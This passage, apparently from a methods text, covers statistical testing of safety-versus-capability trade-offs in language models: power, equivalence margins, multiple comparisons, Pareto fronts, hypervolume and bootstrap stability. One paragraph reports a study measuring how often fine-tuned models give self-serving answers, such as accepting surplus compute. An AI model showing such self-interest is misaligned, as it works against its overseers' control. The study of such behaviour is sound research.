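Wang's rule lets an evaluator plan a comparison before running it. The table assumes 70 percent accuracy, one answer per question and paired scores.

| Questions | Observed gap needed for significance | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
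| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The middle column is 1.96 standard errors. A test would miss a true gap of exactly that size about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to be smaller than the true gap as larger. For a test to detect a gap 80 percent of the time, the usual target, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors. With 500 questions, an evaluator would detect a true tax of 1 point only about 7 percent of the time, so "no significant loss" on a 500-question subset is very likely whether the tax is zero or 1 point.

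Miller gives a fuller formula for n, the number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ with 80 percent probability:

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the data variance of the paired difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average answer variances of the two variants, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the detectable gap from about 13 points to under 8.

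A pilot run gives better inputs than a general rule. With right-or-wrong scores, the evaluator can replace the whole bracket with the share of questions on which the two variants disagree. Questions that both variants always answer the same way take compute but add no information about the difference. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times and removed the questions whose results never changed, which were nearly half of MMLU-Pro. The remaining questions still included 1,662 of the 1,864 disagreements between the original and one compressed model. But scores on such a subset no longer measure ordinary accuracy, so the subset can be used to test whether there is a tax but not to plot its size.

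### Three claims and three tests

"This variant is better" can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own test. In the table, a gain or loss is the observed difference between the two variants, SE is the standard error of that difference, and the margin m is the largest loss the evaluator is willing to ignore.

| Claim | What the results must show |
|---|---|
| Better on both scores | Safety gain − 1.645 × SE is above zero, and so is understanding gain − 1.645 × SE |
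| Safer with no important loss | Safety gain − 1.645 × SE is above zero, and understanding loss + 1.645 × SE is below m |
| No difference detected | The 95% interval includes zero |

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the first two claims are about one direction only.

A variant can be called better on both scores only if it passes a one-sided test on each. This requirement already limits false claims to 5 percent, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for running two tests. It also makes the claim harder to establish. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement and their errors are independent, both will pass only 64 percent of the time.

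A variant can also dominate another by being safer and exactly as accurate, but no finite test can show that two accuracies are exactly equal. In practice, an evaluator can show an improvement on both scores, or an improvement on one with no important loss on the other.

Developers usually want to know whether a safety method makes a model **safer with no important loss** of language understanding. In the 1,000-question example, the tax was 2 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the upper limit is 3.5 points. The variant would pass with a margin of 4 points but fail with a margin of 3. The same results also show that the tax is above zero, which is compatible with passing because a real loss can be too small to matter.

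The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because someone who already knows that the limit is 3.5 can always pass the test by choosing a margin of 4. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect that would matter. For a safety method, this might be the largest loss of accuracy at which the developer would still release the model.

A wide margin makes the test almost meaningless. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to compare each model's accuracy in the two languages. All 12 models that could do the puzzles passed, although paired tests found real differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. The margin matched the puzzles' difficulty bands, but on a trade-off curve it would hide most of the score losses that developers worry about.

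Failing to detect a difference between two variants is not evidence that there is no tax. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean that the effect is negligible or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to find it. To tell these apart, they recommend testing whether the effect could be larger than a stated margin, m, in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, this means checking that the 90 percent interval lies entirely between −m and +m. With 500 questions and 70 percent accuracy, this interval extends 3.4 points either way, so even two variants with identical scores would fail the test for a margin of 1 point.

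Published claims rarely meet this standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that no margin had been set in advance for any of them. Singh also collected two sets of comparisons from public records, 1,707 in total. In the larger set, which covered models compressed by volunteers, 69 percent of comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

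Singh calculates from the typical disagreement rate on MMLU, 14 percent, that an evaluator needs 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for a margin of 1. These figures assume that the true difference is zero, and a real alignment tax below the margin would raise them. By Singh's formula, they give the two-directional test only 60 percent power, not the 80 percent Singh reports. Reaching 80 percent with a margin of 2 points would take about 3,000 questions. The published figures do give 80 percent power for the one-directional test of no important loss, which is the relevant test for an alignment tax.

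### Checking the test on a variant with no change

An evaluator can check the whole procedure by comparing a variant with itself. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The study measured how often two small open models gave unsafe or self-serving answers after training on medical advice, some of it harmful. Every version of the models answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more computing resources than it needed, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance. If the intervals had excluded zero for 10 versions, the standard errors would have been too small.

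A null test covers only the sources of variation that differ between its two runs. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. If an evaluator runs the reference on one server and the variants on another, the null test's two runs should also be on different servers.

For changes that were not significant, Kaplan reported an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 percent interval. With step-by-step reasoning on, a version trained on 75 percent harmful advice gave aligned answers on self-interest at a rate within 3 points of the rate for a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the rate dropped by 4.7 points at 25 percent harmful advice. Kaplan could not rule out a drop of 5 points there, and the observed drop was probably real, because it grew to 15 points at 50 percent harmful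 advice.

Kaplan states that the 5-point reference level was not fixed before the measurements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar bounds and calls them exclusion bounds. Such bounds show which effects the results rule out, but they don't establish equivalence, because nobody had decided beforehand how small an effect had to be to count as negligible.

A bound also applies only to the configuration tested. An earlier test bounded the difference in aligned answers between the model trained on 75 percent harmful advice and its reference at 3 points. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers than the reference. If users can change the reasoning setting, evaluators need to test each setting before claiming that there is no important loss.

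### Comparing many variants

A sweep of eight variants has 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would produce 1.4 false differences on average. Evaluators who would report any significant pair as a finding need to correct for this.

Holm's method is a common way to correct for multiple comparisons. With M comparisons, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/M, the next with 0.05/(M − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false claim to at most 5 percent. To test the claim that one variant is better on both scores, the evaluator uses the larger of the two one-sided p-values.

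The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the MMLU scores of nine models, which form 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Only the overall scores were public, so the tests were unpaired. Paired tests might have found more of the differences significant.

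Planning fewer comparisons is often better than correcting for many. To test whether each of seven safety settings causes a tax, the evaluator needs only the seven comparisons with the reference. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction, so the 1,000-question example above, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, would be significant if it were the only comparison planned. It would not be significant as the smallest of seven p-values, where the threshold is 0.007.

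The same problem arises when an evaluator tests several benchmarks and reports the worst result. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to reach a single decision from several benchmarks. The first pools all the questions, which works best when a loss is spread across benchmarks. The second compares the largest standardised drop with the largest that chance would produce, which suits a loss confined to one benchmark. The third combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between the first two. They flag a model if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05, which could produce false alarms up to 15 percent of the time, though the rate in their simulations was usually lower.

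### Testing the SafeChain tax

The *Safety Tax* results from Huang and colleagues show how these choices apply to published scores. Safety training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's correct answers from 12 to 9 of 30 on AIME24, from 116 to 102 of 198 on GPQA, and from 458 to 437 of 500 on MATH500. Huang and colleagues did not publish intervals, so the ones below are calculated from these counts and the safety results on 1,000 prompts.

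| Change from s1.1-32B (95% interval) | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 29.6 (25.4 to 33.8) | 59.6 (56.5 to 62.7) |
| Tax, macro average | 7.1 (−1.6 to 15.8) | 30.9 (22.9 to 38.9) |
| Tax, pooled average | 5.2 (1.4 to 9.1) | 36.8 (32.4 to 41.2) |

The squared standard error of the loss on benchmark b is SE_b² = p₁(1 − p₁)/n_b + p₂(1 − p₂)/n_b, where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after safety training. These values go into the macro-average formula from the previous section. The standard error of the pooled average is √(Σ n_b² SE_b²)/728. This formula treats each benchmark as a separate stratum, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks do not count as chance variation.

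DirectRefusal clearly has a large tax. SafeChain's safety gain is also clear, but the interval for its macro-average tax includes zero, while the interval for its pooled tax does not. AIME24 causes most of this disagreement because it contributes 84 percent of the variance of the macro-average tax and less than 7 percent of the variance of the pooled tax. Its drop of three questions is not significant by itself. Even if the model lost three questions and gained none, all three changes would be losses one time in eight if losses and gains were equally likely.

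An evaluator who had chosen the macro average in advance, as the earlier section recommended, should report that the tax is probably positive but that this calculation does not establish it. Switching to the pooled average after seeing the results, or quoting MATH500 alone, would be another way of choosing among tests. The MATH500 loss of 4.2 points has a p-value of 0.03, which does not meet the threshold of 0.017 for the smallest of three p-values. The results also do not support a claim of no important loss, because with the macro average they rule out only taxes above 14.4 points at the one-sided 5 percent level.

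These intervals assume one answer per question and independent questions, and they leave out judge error and variation between training runs. The normal approximation is rough for a 30-question test. The biggest limitation is that a paired comparison is impossible without question-level results. If Wang's rule held for these two models, the paired interval for the macro-average tax would be about 0.8 to 13.4, which excludes zero. Huang and colleagues could settle this by publishing which questions each model got right, without running either model again.

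### When errors on the two axes are related

For two finished checkpoints, the errors in the safety and understanding comparisons are normally independent because each comparison uses different questions and separate answers. An unlucky set of exam questions therefore does not affect the safety score. The errors can be correlated if both scores come from the same responses, as when one judge rates each answer for both safety and correctness.

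The two scores are also related when the claim is about a setting instead of a checkpoint, because each training run produces both scores. If the model from one run happens to learn stronger refusal, it may be safer and less accurate, which gives a negative correlation. A run that goes badly wrong may lower both scores.

Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, while on HellaSwag fewer did. A significant paired difference between two checkpoints can therefore come from the training seed rather than the setting being tested.

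To estimate the correlation, the evaluator trains each setting several times and calculates the safety change and the understanding change for every run. Suppose these changes have standard deviations of 3 and 2 points and a correlation of −0.8. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, whereas assuming independence would give 3.6. If the correlation were +0.8, the standard deviation would be 4.8. The test for being better on both scores limits false claims to 5 percent in all three cases, because both parts must pass, but its chance of detecting a real improvement depends on the correlation. The evaluator needs the correlation for any calculation that combines the two scores, and an estimate from only three or four runs will be rough.

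If the reference model shared by every comparison in a sweep scores high on the understanding test by chance, every variant will appear to have lost more understanding than it really did. Repeating the reference more often than the other variants is an efficient way to reduce this error, because one set of extra runs improves every comparison.

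## Drawing the Pareto front and summarising it

Suppose a developer trains a model with a safety penalty, tries six values of the penalty's weight, and tests each variant on 400 risky prompts and 2,000 understanding questions. The results, in percent, are invented:

| Penalty weight | Safety | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 38 | 68.0 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 67.6 |
| 0.4 | 79 | 66.9 |
| 0.6 | 88 | 64.8 |
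| 0.8 | 91 | 60.1 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 55.0 |

One way to find the Pareto front is to sort the variants from safest to least safe and keep each one whose understanding score is higher than all those before it. If two variants have the same safety score, the one with the higher understanding score goes first. The safest variant, 0.8, stays automatically. The next, 1.0, drops out because it scores 55.0 for understanding, compared with 60.1 for 0.8. The remaining variants, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, each set a new high for understanding and stay, so the front has five variants.

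### What to draw

The plot should include all six points, with a hollow marker for the weight of 1.0. Without that point, readers wouldn't learn that raising the weight past 0.8 made the model worse on both safety and understanding. Each point needs its weight printed beside it and error bars on both axes. For the 0.4 variant, the 95 percent intervals extend about 4 points either way on safety and 2 on understanding. These bars describe one variant at a time, so checking whether two variants differ still requires a paired comparison.

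The front should normally be drawn as a staircase. A developer who needs a safety score of at least 84 percent has to use the 0.6 variant, which scores 64.8 percent on understanding, because the 0.4 variant isn't safe enough and nobody has trained one in between. The line should therefore drop to 64.8 just past a safety score of 79 and stay flat to 88. A smooth curve would wrongly suggest that the developer could get about 66 percent on understanding.

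A smooth line is reasonable when the developer can run the settings in between, as with a decoding setting that takes seconds to change, but it is still a guess until someone tests a few of those settings. The developer can also achieve average scores on the straight line between two neighbouring points by sending each request to one of the two variants at random. Splitting requests equally between 0.4 and 0.6 would give average scores of 83.5 and 65.85. But a user who kept repeating a harmful request would soon reach the less safe variant.

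### Hypervolume

Researchers often reduce a front to one number, the hypervolume, so that they can compare methods. With two scores, it is the area between the staircase and a reference point chosen below and to the left of the front. If the front's variants have safety scores s₁ < s₂ < … < s_k and understanding scores u₁ > u₂ > … > u_k, and the reference point is (r_s, r_u),

hypervolume = (s₁ − r_s)(u₁ − r_u) + (s₂ − s₁)(u₂ − r_u) + … + (s_k − s_{k−1})(u_k − r_u)

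This formula assumes that every variant beats the reference point on both scores. Variants that don't are left out. From the reference point (30, 50), the invented sweep has a hypervolume of 1,016.5:

| Safety range | Width | Understanding above 50 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 38 | 8 | 18.0 | 144.0 |
| 38 to 61 | 23 | 17.6 | 404.8 |
| 61 to 79 | 18 | 16.9 | 304.2 |
| 79 to 88 | 9 | 14.8 | 133.2 |
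| 88 to 91 | 3 | 10.1 | 30.3 |

Suppose a rival method produces a single variant at (75, 70). Its hypervolume is 45 × 20 = 900, so the sweep appears better. If the reference point moves to (60, 65), however, the sweep's hypervolume is only 36.8 and the rival's is 75. Most of the sweep's area came from regions that the new reference point excludes, including everything with an understanding score below 65.

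*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, a 2026 paper on search algorithms, describes a common rule for choosing the point. The paper pools the results of all the methods, finds the worst value of each score on the combined front, and subtracts a tenth of the front's range in that score. Here the rival dominates 0.0 and 0.2, so the combined front is the rival, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the rule gives (73.4, 59.11).

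| Reference point | Sweep | Rival | Sweep relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6,106.5 | 5,250 | +16% |
| (30, 50) | 1,016.5 | 900 | +13% |
| (60, 65) | 36.8 | 75 | −51% |
| (73.4, 59.11) | 97.8 | 17.4 | +461% |

The scores are the same in every row. The rule in the last row has a further drawback, because its reference point depends on which methods are compared. For the sweep alone, the reference point would be (32.7, 59.31).

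The choice of reference point also affects which shapes of front score well. According to *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020), a distant reference point favours extreme variants, while a close one gives more weight to those in the middle. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example in which lower scores are better. One set has two extreme solutions, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other has four in between, from (1, 4) to (4, 1). With the reference point at (6, 6), the middle set has the larger hypervolume, 19 to 11. With it at (11, 11), the extreme set has the larger hypervolume, 96 to 94.

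An evaluator should fix the reference point before seeing the results and report it beside every hypervolume. Zero on each axis is easy to justify, and *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses it for accuracy scores. But the hypervolume then includes a lot of area that no developer would care about. A more useful choice is the lowest pair of scores at which the developer would consider releasing the model.

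### A published gain of 14 percent

In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used hypervolume to compare ways of steering a language model while it writes. Their method, also called PARM, trains one small reward model that takes the user's preferred balance of helpfulness and harmlessness as input. An earlier method, GenARM, trains a separate reward model for each goal and combines their outputs. The team used both methods to guide Alpaca-7B, an open model, at 11 balances from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. PARM's hypervolume was 113.38, which is 14.1 percent higher than GenARM's 99.34.

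The appendix defines hypervolume relative to a reference point z but doesn't give its value. Readers can't safely assume it is zero, because both axes are reward-model scores, which have no natural zero. With a different reference point, the 14.1 percent could be larger or smaller, or even negative if PARM's front isn't above GenARM's everywhere.

The paper also reports no intervals or repeated training runs. The gain was 6.1 percent when the same kind of 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca. Without intervals, nobody can tell whether PARM helps the larger model less or the two gains differ by chance. Lin and colleagues did test every method at the same 11 balances, which removes one common source of unfairness.

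### Why noisy fronts look too good

A method tried at more settings has an advantage even if every score is exact, because adding a variant cannot reduce the hypervolume. If the developer in the invented example had tried only the weights 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8, the hypervolume from (30, 50) would have been 958.1. Testing the other weights raised it by 6 percent without any change to the method. A fair comparison tests each method at the same number of settings, spread over a similar range.

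Measurement error makes the advantage larger. Variants with lucky errors are more likely to be on the front, so the measured front tends to be above the true one. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, which *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes as the disappointment to expect after choosing the best of several noisy estimates. It also cites evidence that the resulting overfitting can be as large as the differences between algorithms.

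Suppose every variant of a method has the same true understanding score, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 1 point. On average, the highest of five scores will be 1.2 points too high, and the highest of fifty will be 2.2 points too high. In a real sweep, the variants share part of their error because they answer the same questions, and only the unshared part inflates the front.

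Noise can create a front where there is no trade-off. If ten variants had the same true safety and accuracy, and their errors were independent, about three of them would be on the front on average. The front would slope downwards like a real trade-off because, exact ties aside, whichever of two variants on a front scores higher on safety must score lower on accuracy.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut off models' written reasoning at many points, collected 16 answers at each point, and looked for the point with the highest accuracy. On average, accuracy after the full reasoning was 9.03 points below that peak. When they repeated the calculation with 4 of the 16 answers, the expected drop was 11.07 points. The models and their reasoning were the same in both calculations,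 so the extra 2 points came from picking the highest of a noisier set of scores, as some of the 9.03 points probably did too.

The simplest remedy is to find the front on one set of questions and report its scores on another. *Mind the Gap* (2022), a paper on tuning machine-learning models, warns that settings on the front in the first set can be dominated in the second. The evaluator should plot any such variants anyway, because dropping them and redrawing the front from the new scores would select variants again and bring back the bias that the second set was meant to remove.

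The same problem affects hypervolume on new data, because the usual calculation assumes users know which variants are really best. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) argues that a metric should include the loss from choosing the wrong variant because of misestimated scores. In medical research, *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) measures the gap between a front's hypervolume on the original data and what users get on new data when they choose from the original scores.

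### How often each variant stays on the front

An evaluator can estimate how much a front depends on the particular questions with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. Draw 400 safety prompts at random from the original 400, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the understanding questions, separately within each benchmark. If questions come in groups, draw whole groups.
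2. Use the same draw for every variant, which preserves the pairing between them.
3. Recalculate both scores for each variant and find the front again.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report how often each variant was on the front.

In the invented sweep, 1.0 is off the front because it handled four fewer prompts safely than 0.8. If the two variants disagreed on 20 prompts, with 0.8 safe on 12 and 1.0 safe on the other 8, 1.0 would join the front in about 15 percent of draws. The 0.0 variant is on the front because it answered eight more questions correctly than 0.2. If those two disagreed on 160 questions, 0.0 would leave the front in more than a quarter of draws. The variants in the middle of the sweep would almost never join or leave the front.

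*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to methods that shorten a model's reasoning. It compares Qwen3-8B with five variants that reason more briefly and draws a Pareto front of score against response length for each of four benchmarks. HarmBench and AgentHarm test safety, MMLU-ProX tests knowledge in 29 languages, and FaithEval tests whether a model admits that a passage doesn't contain the answer.

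| Benchmark | Draws with exactly the original front | Least stable member of the original front |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30.8% | Unshortened model, 91.2% |
| AgentHarm | 67.8% | "Be concise" prompt, 77.7% |
| MMLU-ProX | 76.6% | "Be concise" prompt, 84.7% |
| FaithEval | 95.3% | L1-Exact, 97.5% |

The HarmBench front had only two members, the unshortened model and a variant called TokenSkip, and TokenSkip stayed on it in 99.8 percent of draws. The exact front was still unstable because other variants kept joining it. One of these was probably Zeng and colleagues' own preference-trained variant, which scored 65.0 percent to TokenSkip's 65.3, a difference of one prompt in 400. Readers can't check this because the team reports frequencies only for the original members. Reporting them for every variant would have shown which others came close to joining the front.

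These frequencies reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from judge error or variation between training runs. The bootstrap doesn't remove the optimizer's curse either. Each draw adds noise to scores that are already noisy, so the average hypervolume over the draws tends to be higher than the original.

### Near-ties

A variant that is on the front in 95 percent of draws does not have a 95 percent chance of belonging there. Suppose A and B have the same true understanding score and B is clearly safer. B then dominates A, but A will be on the measured front whenever it happens to score higher on understanding. If A's measured understanding score is one standard error above B's, A will be on the front in about 84 percent of draws, and if it is one standard error below, in about 16 percent. Because the true scores are tied, this percentage is equally likely to be anywhere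 from 0 to 100, however many questions the test has.

*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) discusses this weakness for rankings and recommends drawing fewer questions than the test contains. With 400 questions per draw instead of 2,000, A's frequency in the first case would fall from 84 to about 67 percent, which better describes a near-tie. But someone has to choose the smaller number, and real differences between variants also look less certain. An evaluator who doesn't want to make that choice can report the ordinary frequencies along with the size of the gap that keeps each variant on or off the front.

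### Fronts with intervals

Guan and colleagues put intervals around whole fronts. They tested how much reasoning six models could skip without losing accuracy on 963 questions in mathematics, science and coding. Each model wrote 16 separate chains of reasoning per question, and the team calculated the best accuracy available at each average length under three strategies. The models could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 71.4 percent of its length by deciding in advance whether to reason at all, 35.0 percent by setting a length limit for each question, and 14.2 percent by choosing a stopping point for each chain.

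To calculate the intervals, they drew 10,000 samples of questions, using the same questions for all six models, and then sampled from the chains within each question. They recalculated all three fronts for each sample and took the middle 95 percent of accuracies at each of 101 lengths. They didn't estimate results for stopping points they hadn't measured.

The intervals are pointwise, so each has 95 percent coverage at its own length, but the chance that the whole front lies inside the band is lower. If the errors at ten lengths were independent, all ten intervals would contain the true values only about 60 percent of the time. Neighbouring points share most of their data, so the real figure is higher, but the band is still too narrow to support a claim about the whole front.

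A second limitation is that the bootstrap keeps the 16 answers at each stopping point fixed, even though the fronts are built by picking the stopping points where those answers were best. Choosing a stopping point for each chain offers by far the most options, so it probably benefits most from lucky answers. Its peak accuracy of about 81 percent, compared with 76 for length limits and 73 for the all-or-nothing choice, may therefore overstate its real advantage. Scoring the chosen stopping points on new answers would show by how much.

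### Testing the uncertain variants more

Giving every variant the same number of questions is wasteful when some are clearly on or off the front. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents an algorithm that concentrates on those whose position is uncertain, to find the front with as few comparisons as possible. It is designed for arenas, where people choose the better of two models' answers and each model has a separate quality score for each objective, such as code or mathematics.

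In each round, the algorithm compares every undecided model with randomly chosen opponents on every objective and updates the model's win rates. When the evidence is strong enough, it accepts a model onto the front or rejects it. The next round is longer and tests only the models still undecided. Accepted and rejected models remain available as opponents so that win rates keep the same meaning throughout.

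Shan and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the exact front with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the sum of 1/gap² over the models, where a model's gap is the margin that decides whether it is on the front. They also prove that no method with the same guarantee can use many fewer comparisons in the worst case. The guarantee requires every gap to be above zero, and with an exact tie the algorithm might never stop. To make ties less of a problem, they reject a model only if another beats it on every objective, which is a stricter test than ordinary dominance.

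With δ at 5 percent, the algorithm found the right front in all 100 trials on each of three sets of recorded votes, which covered 35 general models, 8 search models and 12 vision models. Three methods that spread their comparisons evenly were also always right, but needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many comparisons. The most informative baseline, a version of the same algorithm that never stops testing a model early, needed 4 to 17 times as many. In simulations where all the dominated models were equally hard to reject, stopping early saved almost nothing. The right front in the real-data trials was defined by the recorded votes, so the trials don't test whether those votes reflect the models' true quality.

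Safety and understanding scores are averages of right-or-wrong results, much like win rates, so an evaluator could adapt the method to a sweep, though Shan and colleagues did not test this. In the invented example, 0.0 is on the front by 0.4 points of understanding, and 1.0 is off it by 1 point of safety. Under the 1/gap² rule, confirming that 0.0 is on the front would take about six times as many questions as confirming that 1.0 is off it. The evaluator might reasonably stop sooner, since a developer is unlikely to care about 0.4 points of understanding when 0.2 is 23 points safer.

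## Picking one setting from the curve

In the invented sweep, the Pareto front excludes only one of the six penalty weights, 1.0. The other five variants have safety scores from 38 to 91 percent, and none of them dominates another. To choose one, the developer has to decide how much language understanding to give up for a gain in safety.

### Limits and exchange rates

One way to pick a setting is to limit the loss of language understanding. If the model may lose at most 1.5 points relative to the variant with no penalty, the safest choice is a penalty of 0.4, which loses 1.1 points. Another way is to set a minimum safety score and take the most accurate variant above it. With a minimum of 85 percent, that is the variant with a penalty of 0.6.

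The developer can also add the two scores together:

total = safety + w × understanding

Here w is the exchange rate, the number of safety points that one point of understanding is worth. With equal weights (w = 1), 0.6 has the highest total. Moving from 0.6 to 0.4 gains 2.1 points of understanding and costs 9 points of safety, so 0.4 becomes the better choice once w exceeds 9/2.1, or 4.3. The same calculation for the other neighbouring pairs gives the best variant at every exchange rate:

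| Safety points per point of understanding | Best variant |
|---|---|
| Below 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 0.64 to 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 4.3 to 25.7 | 0.4 |
| 25.7 to 57.5 | 0.2 |
| Above 57.5 | 0.0 |

Readers don't need an exact exchange rate between the two scores to use this table, because two people whose rates differ by a factor of six could still agree on a setting of 0.6.

### Dents in the front

Every variant on this front is the best choice at some exchange rate, but other fronts can include variants that never are. If the 0.4 variant had scored 65.5 on understanding instead of 66.9, it would still be on the front, because 0.6 scores only 64.8. But it would lie below the straight line from 0.2 to 0.6, so no exchange rate would make it the best. The 0.6 variant would have a higher total at rates below 9.6, and 0.2 would at rates above 9.6. A developer with a safety floor of 75 percent would still choose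 0.4.

Das and Dennis (1997) examined the weaknesses of weighted sums in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. If the whole front curves inwards, a weighted sum finds only the two ends (*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, 2024). Skipping a dent is reasonable if the developer can split requests between variants and accepts the risk that users who repeat a harmful request will reach the less safe one. Sending two thirds of requests to the variant at 0.6 and the rest to the one at 0.2 would match the safety score of the variant in the dent and average 65.7 on understanding.

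### Why the knee moves

Some developers try to avoid setting an exchange rate by choosing the knee of the curve, where a small gain on one score starts to require a large loss on the other. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) defines the knee precisely. Each variant has a best switch, which is the move to another variant that gains the most on one score per point lost on the other. The knee is the variant whose best switch gains the least per point lost. In the invented sweep it is 0.6, where the best switch gains only 0.64 points of safety per point of understanding lost.

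Rescaling the axes implicitly sets an exchange rate between safety and understanding. If the evaluator rescales both axes so that the front runs from 0 to 1 on each, a point of understanding counts as much as 6.7 points of safety, because the front spans 53 points of safety but only 7.9 of understanding. The knee then moves to 0.4. If the evaluator includes the dominated 1.0 variant when setting the scale, a point of understanding counts as much as 4.1 points of safety, and the knee moves back to 0.6.

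Another definition of the knee is the point on the front farthest from the straight line between its two ends. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) includes this definition. Rescaling an axis doesn't move this knee, because it multiplies every point's distance from the line by the same factor. But the knee depends on which extreme settings the developer tried. In the invented sweep, it is at 0.4, but it would be at 0.6 without the 0.0 variant.

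### Applying the limit to the bound

The 0.6 variant's measured safety score of 88 percent is above the floor of 85, but its true score may not be. A more careful rule requires the lower confidence bound to meet the floor. At the one-sided 95 percent level, this bound is the score minus 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 1 point, the bound is 86.4 and 0.6 still qualifies. With a standard error of 2 points, the bound is 84.7, so the developer would have to use 0.8 and lose another 4.7 points of understanding. The sweep's 400 safety prompts give a standard error of 1.6 points, so 0.6 would only just qualify, before accounting for judge error.

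The same rule is much harder to meet when the limit is a 1.5-point loss of understanding. If the standard error of each difference from the reference is 1 point, the upper bound on the loss is 2.7 points for 0.4 and 2.0 points for 0.2. Both exceed the limit, so only the variant with no safety penalty remains. Showing that 0.4 meets the limit would take about 17 times as many questions. A developer who can't run that many could apply the bound only to the safety score, where a mistake would probably do more harm, and judge understanding by the measured loss.

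Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, show how often point estimates can mislead. In one example, they chose settings for a wireless network that had to keep its average delay under 10 milliseconds, and repeated the choice on 100 random splits of the data. Settings chosen by their measured averages broke the limit in 66 percent of the runs, while a method that tested each setting against the limit kept violations within the permitted 20 percent.

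Testing several variants raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) deals with this by finding the Pareto front on one dataset and testing the variants on it in sequence on another. In the invented sweep, the evaluator could start with 0.8, continue with 0.6 and 0.4, and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5 percent level, because no unsafe variant can pass unless the first unsafe one in the sequence passes.

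Sometimes no variant qualifies. *CAPO* (2026), which presents a method for optimising the prompts of AI agents, notes that a whole Pareto front can lie outside the permitted region. In the invented sweep, a floor of 92 percent would rule out every variant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that trains a model on one part of the data and uses another part to calculate an upper bound on the model's average harmfulness. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

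In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, the method never returned an unsafe model. That is barely enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. Every model passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches unsafe ones. "Unsafe" means a high score from a trained cost model, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cost model's mistakes.

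### Why the chosen variant looks too good

The lucky errors that inflate a measured front also inflate the score of a variant chosen from it. If all six variants were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring variant would look about 2.5 points better than it is, on average.

The bias is smaller when the variants really differ. By a formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the average overstatement is

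κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

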